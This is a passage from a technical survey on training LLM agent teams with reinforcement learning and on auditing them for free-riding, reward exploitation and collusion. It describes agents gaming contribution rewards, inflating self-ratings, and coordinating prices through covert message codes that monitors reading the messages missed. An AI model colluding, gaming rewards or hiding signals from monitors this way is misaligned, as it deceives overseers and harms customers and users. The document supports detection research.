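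The method could still help by reducing noise. Li and colleagues show when it does, but they compare it with a shared reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. That step would cancel any solo result the trainer subtracted equally from every reward in a group. If each rollout has its own solo attempt, the subtraction can add noise. With a joint success rate of 70% and a solo rate of 60%, the reward's variance for a given problem rises from 0.21 to 0.45. This calculation does not describe Li and colleagues' full method, because they also reshape the rewards before training.

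In the GRPO experiments, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward on MATH-500 for all four base models. Other results were mixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, CCPO scored 45.0% on AMC23, compared with 57.5% for the shared reward, a difference of five problems out of 40. CCPO also made extra calls to the answer checker. Accuracy alone does not show whether the Thinker did more useful work.

Removing one agent at a time can mismeasure the agents' contributions in a larger team. If either of two agents could solve a problem alone, removing one changes nothing, so both receive 0. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that when agents interact, an agent's contribution depends on which others are present. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join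 the team. In this example, whichever agent joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each receives 0.5.

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), uses an approximation of the Shapley value. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), it combines this with a reward for the whole team and a reward for using tools well. In the planner and reasoner example, a pure Shapley reward could encourage the planner to do everything itself, because in a team of two, half of an agent's reward depends on what it can achieve alone.

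An agent can also exploit a contribution reward by making its partner depend on it. If the trainer estimates an agent's contribution by deleting its messages from a finished conversation, the agent could define its own notation and persuade its partner to use it. The agent would then look indispensable, because the rest of the conversation makes no sense without its messages. CCPO avoids this by having the Solver make a fresh attempt without the Thinker's text.

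Li and colleagues also propose SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. A correct team answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the ratings shift an agent's reward by up to 0.2. Agents don't gain from mutual praise, because the ratings are converted into shares that add up to 1. But an agent that expects the answer to be correct can gain by praising itself and criticising its partner. If every answer in a group is correct, the ratings alone determine the update.

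Even with these methods, it is still necessary to check what each agent does. Other training methods do not directly address free-riding, where an agent is rewarded for its partners' work without contributing. One example, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), is a multi-agent version of GRPO with a shared team reward.

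### Making bonuses depend on progress

For a reward like the one in the dining-philosophers study, changing the bonus seems better than dividing the credit differently. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest giving the no-deadlock bonus only when the philosophers eat, or making meals the main reward, but they tested neither change.

If one meal unlocks the whole bonus, a single meal earns the group 0.972 and a second meal lowers the reward, so the agents could learn to have one philosopher eat while the others do nothing. Multiplying the bonus by the share of philosophers who have eaten removes this problem, because each additional philosopher who eats then raises the reward (last column of the table).

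Even this version can be exploited in a longer episode. After every philosopher has eaten once, a sixth meal makes the shares unequal again, which would lower the reward from 1.100 to 1.072 in a five-round episode. Over more rounds, each meal is worth even less. The agents could therefore learn to stop after one meal each. Rewarding only the total number of meals would avoid this, but a few philosophers could then keep eating while the rest go hungry.

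A simple check before training is to calculate the reward for agents that do nothing and for agents that make only a little progress. In this study, it would have revealed the free bonus for doing nothing and shown that the first meal lowers the reward.

### When training together produces real collaboration

Training agents together does not always make them passive. In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) used a method called MAPoRL to train small language models to discuss problems over several turns. Each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own. A separately trained verifier estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. An agent's reward combined the score of its current answer with the average score of all agents' later answers.

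The experiments trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using PPO, not GRPO. In the main test, three copies of Phi-3-mini discussed school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In the second turn, the untrained agents changed 10.2% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong. After training, they changed 14.3% from wrong to right and 2.3% from right to wrong.

The improvement came from the discussion rather than better mathematics. When the models answered without seeing a discussion, the untrained one scored 60.9%, and the versions trained for the second and third turns scored 60.4% and 61.1%. The skill at discussion also carried over to another task. Over three turns of mathematics discussion, agents trained on a task about logical relations between sentences improved from 67.7% to 72.0%, while untrained agents started at the same score and fell to 64.0%.

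Imitating good discussions did not have this effect. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,280 of the best recorded discussions, its accuracy fell by about 11 points in both the second and third turns. They did not test whether much more data would have helped.

Several features of MAPoRL make idling less attractive than in ReMA. Every agent must give its own answer, and a blank one would presumably get a low score from the verifier. An agent can still earn reward in the last turn by copying a partner's correct answer. This would fail if every agent waited for another to solve the problem, but in the main experiment training began only in the second turn, so the untrained model always supplied the first answers. The two methods differ in their tasks and update rules, so comparing them does not show which feature matters most.

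Bonuses for influencing the other agents were not clearly useful. They shifted the balance between good and bad changes in the majority's answer by at most about 0.3 percentage points. The paper's labels for the two measures also appear to be swapped, so it is hard to tell which bonus helped.

Park and colleagues argue that agents need to train with partners that also learn. In their simplified game, collaborating lowers an agent's reward now but can raise everyone's reward later. An agent mostly avoided collaborating when it trained with a partner whose fixed policy was to collaborate 50–70% of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more. These results are equilibria calculated for the game, not observations of trained language models, and they depend on the task needing enough contributions from both agents. If one agent's contribution is enough, the other has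 a reason to do nothing when its partner is reliable.

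## Testing trained agents for collusion

High rewards can come from good work, a flaw in the reward or collusion, so a reviewer cannot tell from a reward curve whether trained agents collude. The reviewer can begin with checks that need only logs and a sample of outputs, then run tests that replay episodes. These tests take more compute, but they show how agents respond to situations that never came up in training.

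### Comparing the reward with an outside measure

The easiest check is to score some episodes with a measure that was not used in the reward. For a coder and a tester, this could be a set of hidden tests. For agents rewarded for agreeing, it could be a small labelled set, because agreement can keep rising while accuracy falls. If the reward rises and the outside score does not, the agents are probably exploiting the proxy reward, though not necessarily together.

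The result depends on the reference point. In the pricing game of Tran and Yu, the reward is profit, so a natural outside measure is consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay. They do not report it, but it follows from the game's demand formula:

$$S = 0.25 \ln\left(1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}\right)$$

At the untrained agent's typical price of 8.60, almost nobody buys and the customers' surplus is about zero. Two agents trained in self-play charge 1.50, which gives a surplus of 0.69, and two trained against the cheating rival charge 2.00, which gives 0.27. Both kinds of training therefore raise profits and customers' surplus relative to the untrained agent, so the harm to customers is visible only in comparison with the Nash price, which gives a surplus of 0.72.

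For cooperative tasks, Nakamura and colleagues measure the harm as regret. In their Colosseum framework, each agent controls some of the decisions in a joint plan, such as which hospital takes which patient, and a known function $F$ scores the whole plan. The regret is

$$F(x^*) - F(x),$$

where $x$ is the plan the agents chose and $x^*$ is the best plan. The best plan is often impractical to find, so they interpret $x^*$ as the plan the same system produces without collusion. If that plan scores 90 and the observed one scores 75, the regret is 15.

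Agents that are bad at the task can also produce regret, so a reviewer has to check whether a subgroup gained from the loss. The tasks in Colosseum have a single round of actions, which makes it easier to trace a loss to particular agents but gives agents no chance to punish a deviation later. Regret on these tasks can therefore be evidence of collusion in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense.

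### Looking for groups that no longer differ

The training logs also contain the variance of the rewards in each comparison group. When it is zero, GRPO learns nothing from the group. In two of Tran and Yu's self-play runs in the trading game, every session in every group earned the same return by the last five iterations.

Zero variance shows that training has stopped, but not whether the agents have learned to collude. In the pricing game, one self-play run reached zero variance after 39 iterations, at close to the Nash price. The agents trained against tit-for-tat had nearly reached it by iteration 25, at about the monopoly price.

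A price that stops changing can also have a trivial cause. Llama-3.2-1B began to reply with a bare number instead of the required format. The software could not read these replies, so the market kept the previous price. In two of five runs, nearly every reply became unreadable within 40 iterations. All the samples in a group then had the same outcome, so learning stalled. Tran and Yu retrained the agents with no reward for unreadable replies. A reviewer should therefore check the share of valid outputs before looking for a strategic explanation.

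If the outputs are valid but the outside score is poor, the next step is to force a better action in a few episodes, first for one agent and then for all of them. If the action increases reward only when all of them take it, as in the contribution game, the agents are in a degenerate equilibrium. If it increases an agent's reward when that agent takes it alone, as with the price war, the agents have not tried it often enough.

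To check whether an agent contributes, a reviewer can replace its messages with blanks and have the other agents retry the task. This needs a fairly large sample, because with 200 tasks in each condition and a success rate of about 70%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 9 percentage points. Measuring an agent's influence on its partner's next step takes less compute, but a confident mistake can score high.

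### Swapping in a partner from another run

Agents that trained together may rely on habits that other agents do not share. To test for this, a reviewer can repeat the training with different random seeds and pair agents from different runs. If the original pairs do well and the mixed pairs do badly, the agents depend on conventions specific to their own run.

Swapping in a verifier from another run reveals more if the reviewer also has an independent measure of correctness. Suppose a verifier approves 95% of its own generator's answers, a verifier from another run approves 60% of the same answers, and 58% are correct. The first verifier must be too lenient, since it approves far more answers than are correct. If the second verifier also approved 95%, the swap alone would not reveal that both were too lenient.

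Separate runs can easily share a fault because they usually start from the same base model. When Tran and Yu paired an agent trained against tit-for-tat with one trained against the cheating rival, both charged 2.00, the same price each charged when paired with copies of itself, so the swap alone did not reveal that they followed different rules. A partner from another model family, or a scripted partner with known behaviour, is a harder test.

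An agent that does well with its training partner may behave differently with a new one. In one of the nine seeds trained against the cheater, the agent's prices, profits and replies to cheating during training were similar to those in the other eight. When two copies of that agent played each other, they undercut each other until they were selling below cost.

A swap can also provide some evidence about enforcement. In *PROVE*, for example, the untrained agent did not retaliate against a partner that rejected its work. Changing a single action tests enforcement more directly, because the partner in a swap differs in many ways at once.

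### Forcing one agent to deviate

Tran and Yu's audit tests what would happen if a member of a suspected cartel cheated. They save a running market and clone it, including both agents' histories and notes and all future random draws. In the clone, they lower one agent's price for a single period. They then let both copies continue, for eight more periods in the tests of trained pricing agents.

The random seed for each model call depends only on the session, the agent and the period, so the two copies use the same seeds. Any difference between them should come from the forced price. Tran and Yu checked this in the trading game by running pairs of copies with no forced price. With a model on their own servers, the copies gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls. Through OpenAI's interface, where the same seed less reliably produces the same answer, they agreed in only 23–45%. The extra noise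 makes the average less certain but does not bias it.

The main result is the rival's response per unit of the cut:

$$\text{response} = \frac{\text{rival's next price in the unaltered copy} - \text{rival's next price in the clone}}{\text{deviator's usual price} - \text{deviator's forced price}}$$

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and one of them is forced to cut its price by 10%, or 0.18, to 1.63 in the clone. If, in the next period, the rival charges 1.81 in the unaltered copy and 1.63 in the clone, the response is 0.18/0.18, or 1, which means the rival matched the full cut.

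A seller's response to a competitor's price cut suggests punishment only if it is larger than the response that would maximise the seller's current profit. When a competitor becomes cheaper, a seller can usually earn more by lowering its own price somewhat, even if it cares only about the current period. The demand formula determines the size of this best response. At a price of 1.81, it is 0.43 per unit of the cut, so a rival that maximises its current profit would charge about 1.73.

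The audit also tests whether the cut is profitable. The table gives the deviator's gains in units of one period's Nash profit. The calculation uses a discount factor of 0.95 and assumes that the deviator returns to 1.81 after one period and the rival does so after two.

| Rival's reply | Rival's next price | Deviator's immediate gain | Discounted change in the next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
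| None | 1.81 | +0.18 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Best response | 1.73 | +0.18 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Full match | 1.63 | +0.18 | −0.42 | −0.24 |

Tran and Yu calculated the totals for a session in which GPT-5.2 charged this price. They classify a rival as punishing if its response to a price cut is significantly above the best-response baseline and the cut is not clearly profitable. For trained pairs, they use the term "enforcement" only if the agents also hold a high price and a 10% cut loses money.

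The profit figure is a weaker sign of collusion than the size of the rival's response. When Tran and Yu repeated the test on a version of GPT-5.2 told to consider only the current period, the price cuts lost about as much profit, although the rival's response was no stronger than a best response. The deviator's own later prices had also changed. Tran and Yu therefore judge GPT-5.2 by the size of the rival's response.

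### How equal profits hid different strategies

The audit matters most when two pairs of agents look identical from outside. Tran and Yu compared agents trained against tit-for-tat with agents trained against the cheating rival, each paired with a copy of itself. These are the results for the first seed of each kind:

| | Trained against tit-for-tat | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | 2.00 | 2.00 |
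| Profit relative to Nash | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response per unit of a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Deviator's gain over nine periods | +0.39 | −0.18 |

An investigator with only price and profit records could not tell the pairs apart.

The mixed pair from the partner swap gave the same result. When Tran and Yu forced the agent trained against tit-for-tat to cut its price, its partner matched the cut in full for about five periods, and the cut lost 0.49. When they forced the partner to cut instead, the first agent did not respond, and the cut gained 0.40. Together, the swap and the forced cuts showed that the partner was enforcing the price.

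Earlier evidence of punishment by language models relied on ordinary price records. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes how Fish and colleagues predicted an agent's price from both firms' previous prices:

$$p_i^t = \alpha_i + \gamma\, p_i^{t-1} + \delta\, p_j^{t-1} + \varepsilon_i^t$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the agent's price persists and $\delta$ how much it follows its rival's. Fish and colleagues took a positive $\delta$ as consistent with reward and punishment, since the agent lowers its price after the rival does. But a seller that only maximises its current profit would also do this. When Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current period, $\delta$ was 0.21, about twice the value for GPT-4 in the original study. The regression was uninformative for the trained pairs, because the agents charged the same price in nearly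 every period.

### Ruling out other explanations

The audit includes three controls for other causes of a high price or a strong response. The first is a placebo agent with no reason to collude, such as a trader without a rival, an agent told to consider only the current period, or one trained with a discount factor of zero. If the placebo behaves like the agent being tested, collusion probably isn't the cause.

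The suspect and the placebo may settle at different prices, which can change how they respond to a price cut. To compare them fairly, Tran and Yu forced both sellers to charge 2.00 for eight periods before a 10% cut. Agents trained against the cheater still matched the cut in full, while the placebo trained with a discount factor of zero followed only slightly and agents from self-play did not respond.

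A second control changes the scale of the market. If all costs and prices increase tenfold, an equilibrium should increase with them, whereas a habit tied to particular numbers may not. The same applies to the volume of background trading in the trading game. When that volume quadrupled, two prompted Qwen3-8B agents barely changed their orders. Tran and Yu's collusion index, which is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 for a cartel, went from −5.10 to +1.37, so nearly the same orders looked extremely competitive in one market and collusive in the other.

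The scale test can reveal a fixed pricing habit, but it cannot rule out enforcement. When Tran and Yu multiplied prices by ten, two of the four pairs that had enforced a high price at the original scale lowered their prices to about cost. Their original high price was therefore partly a habit tied to particular numbers.

The third control uses agents known to punish price cuts. Without it, a finding of no punishment could mean that the test is too weak to detect it. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price and to charge the Nash price for one period after a rival's cut. These agents lowered their price by 1.72 for each unit of the cut, and the deviator lost 2.19 times one period's Nash profit.

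Forcing a price rise helps to identify the rule behind a response. Agents from two of the enforcing seeds copied a rise as fully as a cut, so they were following their rival in both directions. Q-learning agents lowered their prices after both rises and cuts, which suggests that they react to any departure from the usual price.

### False alarms and missed punishment

The audit came closest to a false alarm with Qwen3-32B, which Tran and Yu prompted but did not train. When one copy cut its price to the level that would maximise its current profit, the other cut its own price by 0.51 for each unit of the first cut. The best-response baseline was between 0.29 and 0.43 across their pricing tests of this kind, so the response alone looked like punishment. But the placebo, whose instructions gave it no reason to deter future cuts, responded by 0.48. A 10% cut was also profitable, so the rival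 was not enforcing collusion.

Training with GRPO did not remove this problem. A Llama-3.2-1B agent trained with a discount factor of zero lowered its price by 0.59 for each unit of a rival's price cut, when a best response would have been 0.41. A reviewer who compared the agent only with the baseline could have mistaken its response for punishment of the rival.

Running many tests can also produce false alarms. Tran and Yu ran 140 deviation tests on traders that had no instructions to punish, and two showed a significant response. They expected about three by chance.

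An audit can also miss punishment if the agents cannot clearly see deviations. In one version of the trading game, agents told to punish saw only the total of all orders, which included random background trades. They often punished each other when nobody had deviated, but their average response to a real deviation was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Tran and Yu call the mistaken punishments "false alarms", meaning errors by the agents, not the audit.

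Testing with a single small price cut may miss an agent that responds only to large or repeated cuts. The response can also depend on when the cut is made. For one agent that had learned price wars from forced examples, a 20% cut from 2.00 in period 3 set off a price war and cost the deviator 3.83 times one period's Nash profit. In period 51, the rival only followed the cut, and the deviator lost 0.39 times that profit. The test therefore needs several sizes of cut, starting prices and points in the episode.

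A test for collusion also needs several training runs. Trained agents often behave almost the same way every time, so repeated tests of one agent can give a very narrow confidence interval without showing what another run would produce. Even for one agent, the result can change with the test's settings. In one of the four enforcing seeds, a 10% cut lost 0.06 in the main audit but gained 0.06 in a rerun that started from different states and used a slightly lower discount factor.

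The audit is practical where episodes are easy to copy, since the forced deviations need about as many model calls as the ordinary play before them. Episodes are harder to copy when agents use files, web services or long-term memory, because the copy must include everything the agents can change. Tran and Yu suggest testing such agents in a sandbox replica of their market or comparing deviations across similar markets, which would give less precise results.

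The same design could test two agents that review each other's work. An evaluator would clone an episode, replace one approval with a rejection, and measure how much more often the rejected agent then rejects its partner's work. An increase could be retaliation, or the agent might have learned a stricter standard from the rejection. A second clone, in which an outsider issues the same rejection, would help separate the two. Tran and Yu tested only pricing and trading, so this extension is untested.

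### Reading what the agents write

These tests are needed even if evaluators also search the agents' messages for plans to collude. Nakamura and colleagues used a language model to judge conversations and regret-based measures to judge actions. They tested 19 models by giving pairs of agents a private channel in an otherwise cooperative task, without telling them to collude. Most models showed some tendency to collude under these conditions.

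The two measures sometimes gave different results. Agents often planned to collude but then chose non-collusive actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A judge that reads only the conversation would overstate the harm in these cases. It could also miss agents that discuss the task innocently while their actions favour the coalition.

Tran and Yu found a similar mismatch between what agents say and what they do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched price cuts. Open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses, but none retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, about four in five messages proposed acting together, yet no trader responded to a forced deviation.

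Garra explains that Fish and colleagues also reset finished simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, so the notes affected its prices. The experiment tested whether the agent acted to avoid punishment, but did not establish whether its rival would have punished it.

### Testing whether a message carries a private code

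Agents might also coordinate through messages that look innocent. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for this by rewording a message without changing its meaning. If the original wording contained a private signal, rewording it should change how the intended partner acts, but not how an agent that doesn't know the code acts.

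The reviewer replays the partner's recorded prompt several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one, then compares how often the partner raises, holds or lowers its price. The outsider is a fresh copy of the same model in the same role. It sees the public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

Let $P_L$ be agent $L$'s distribution of actions after the original message and $P'_L$ the one after the reworded message. The agent's sensitivity to the wording is the total variation distance between them, averaged over turns:

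$$D(L) = \text{average of } \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P_L(a) - P'_L(a)|$$

The final measure is the gap $D(\text{partner}) - D(\text{outsider})$. For example, if the partner lowers its price in 80% of its replies to the original message and 20% of its replies to the reworded one, and otherwise holds it, its sensitivity is 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price 30% of the time in both cases, its sensitivity is zero and the gap is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the difference that random variation between replies would produce.

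He tried the test in a simulated auction with three sellers and three buyers. In the conditions with a code, a surface feature of one seller's messages signaled to a second seller whether to hold or lower its price. Five conditions, with ten markets each, separated the code from other ways of colluding. The last two rows of the table come from the same ten markets.

| Condition | Gap | 95% interval | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers' messages |
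|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

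The gap clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. The gap was near zero in the openly stated condition, and not just because the outsider ignored the messages, since it responded a little to their meaning.

Monitors that read only the messages could not tell the conditions apart. One that read the signalling seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets, partly because the design had that seller use the same script with the code as with a joint reward alone. The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged more markets without a code than with one. It reacted to sellers who talked openly about minimum prices, including in markets that Denamganaï had set up as free of collusion. Those flags are errors only if such talk does not count as collusion.

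The test's main weakness is that it misses collusion that comes from shared incentives alone. Two sellers with a joint reward can keep prices high without signaling to each other, and the gap in that condition was −0.01. The test also misses codes carried by the choice of topic, because rewording a message doesn't change its topic. A positive gap proves only that the agents are using a private channel, which could be harmless shorthand.

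If self-play training had put a code into the model's weights, an outsider with the same weights would share it, and the gap would shrink. A reviewer should therefore add an outsider that is either a copy of the model from before training or a model from another family. Denamganaï proposes using another model family as future work. But an outsider with different weights may respond differently for unrelated reasons, so the reviewer would also need to compare the agents on messages that contain no code.

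Rose and colleagues use activation probes, which are small classifiers that learn to recognise a property from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe requires access to those numbers and, usually, examples already labelled as collusive or honest. Denamganaï objects that such a signal can be present without any partner acting on it. A positive probe result is therefore a reason to run one of the behavioural tests.

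### Choosing the deciding test

Tran and Yu ran their audit and the partner swap on small models trained with GRPO. They also audited Q-learning agents, agents trained with PPO and prompted models. Colosseum, Fish and colleagues, and Garra used prompted models that had not been trained for the task. The partner-outsider test also used such models, with a scripted signaller and a code supplied by the experimenter. It is therefore unknown how well that test would detect a code that agents had developed during GRPO training.

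| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but the outside score does not | Exploitation of the proxy reward | Score the same outputs with a grounded check, then swap partners to see whether the high reward depends on the pair |
| Agreement rises while accuracy falls | Convergence on wrong answers | Measure accuracy on a small labelled set |
| Most groups have equal rewards and the outside score is poor | Unreadable outputs, too little exploration or a degenerate equilibrium | Check that outputs are valid, then force a better action for one agent and for all of them |
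| The team does as well when one agent's messages are blank | An idle or redundant agent | Let the others make fresh attempts on a larger sample of tasks |
| A pair does well together and badly with other partners | Conventions specific to one training run | Test with partners from several runs and another model family |
| A verifier approves far more of its partner's work than is correct | A lenient verifier, possibly through joint training | Give the same work to an independent verifier and compare both with the truth |
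| Prices are high and a forced cut brings no response | A fixed habit, or an agent that has learned to avoid punishment | Change the scale of prices and review the training partner |
| Prices are high, the response exceeds both the baseline and the placebo's, and the cut loses money | Strict collusion | Repeat the forced deviation across cut sizes, starting states and training runs |
| The partner reacts to a change of wording and the outsider does not | A private channel | Repeat with an outsider that has different weights, then measure whether the exchange harms anyone |
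| The agents discuss collusion but the task score is normal | Collusion on paper | Measure regret and force a deviation |
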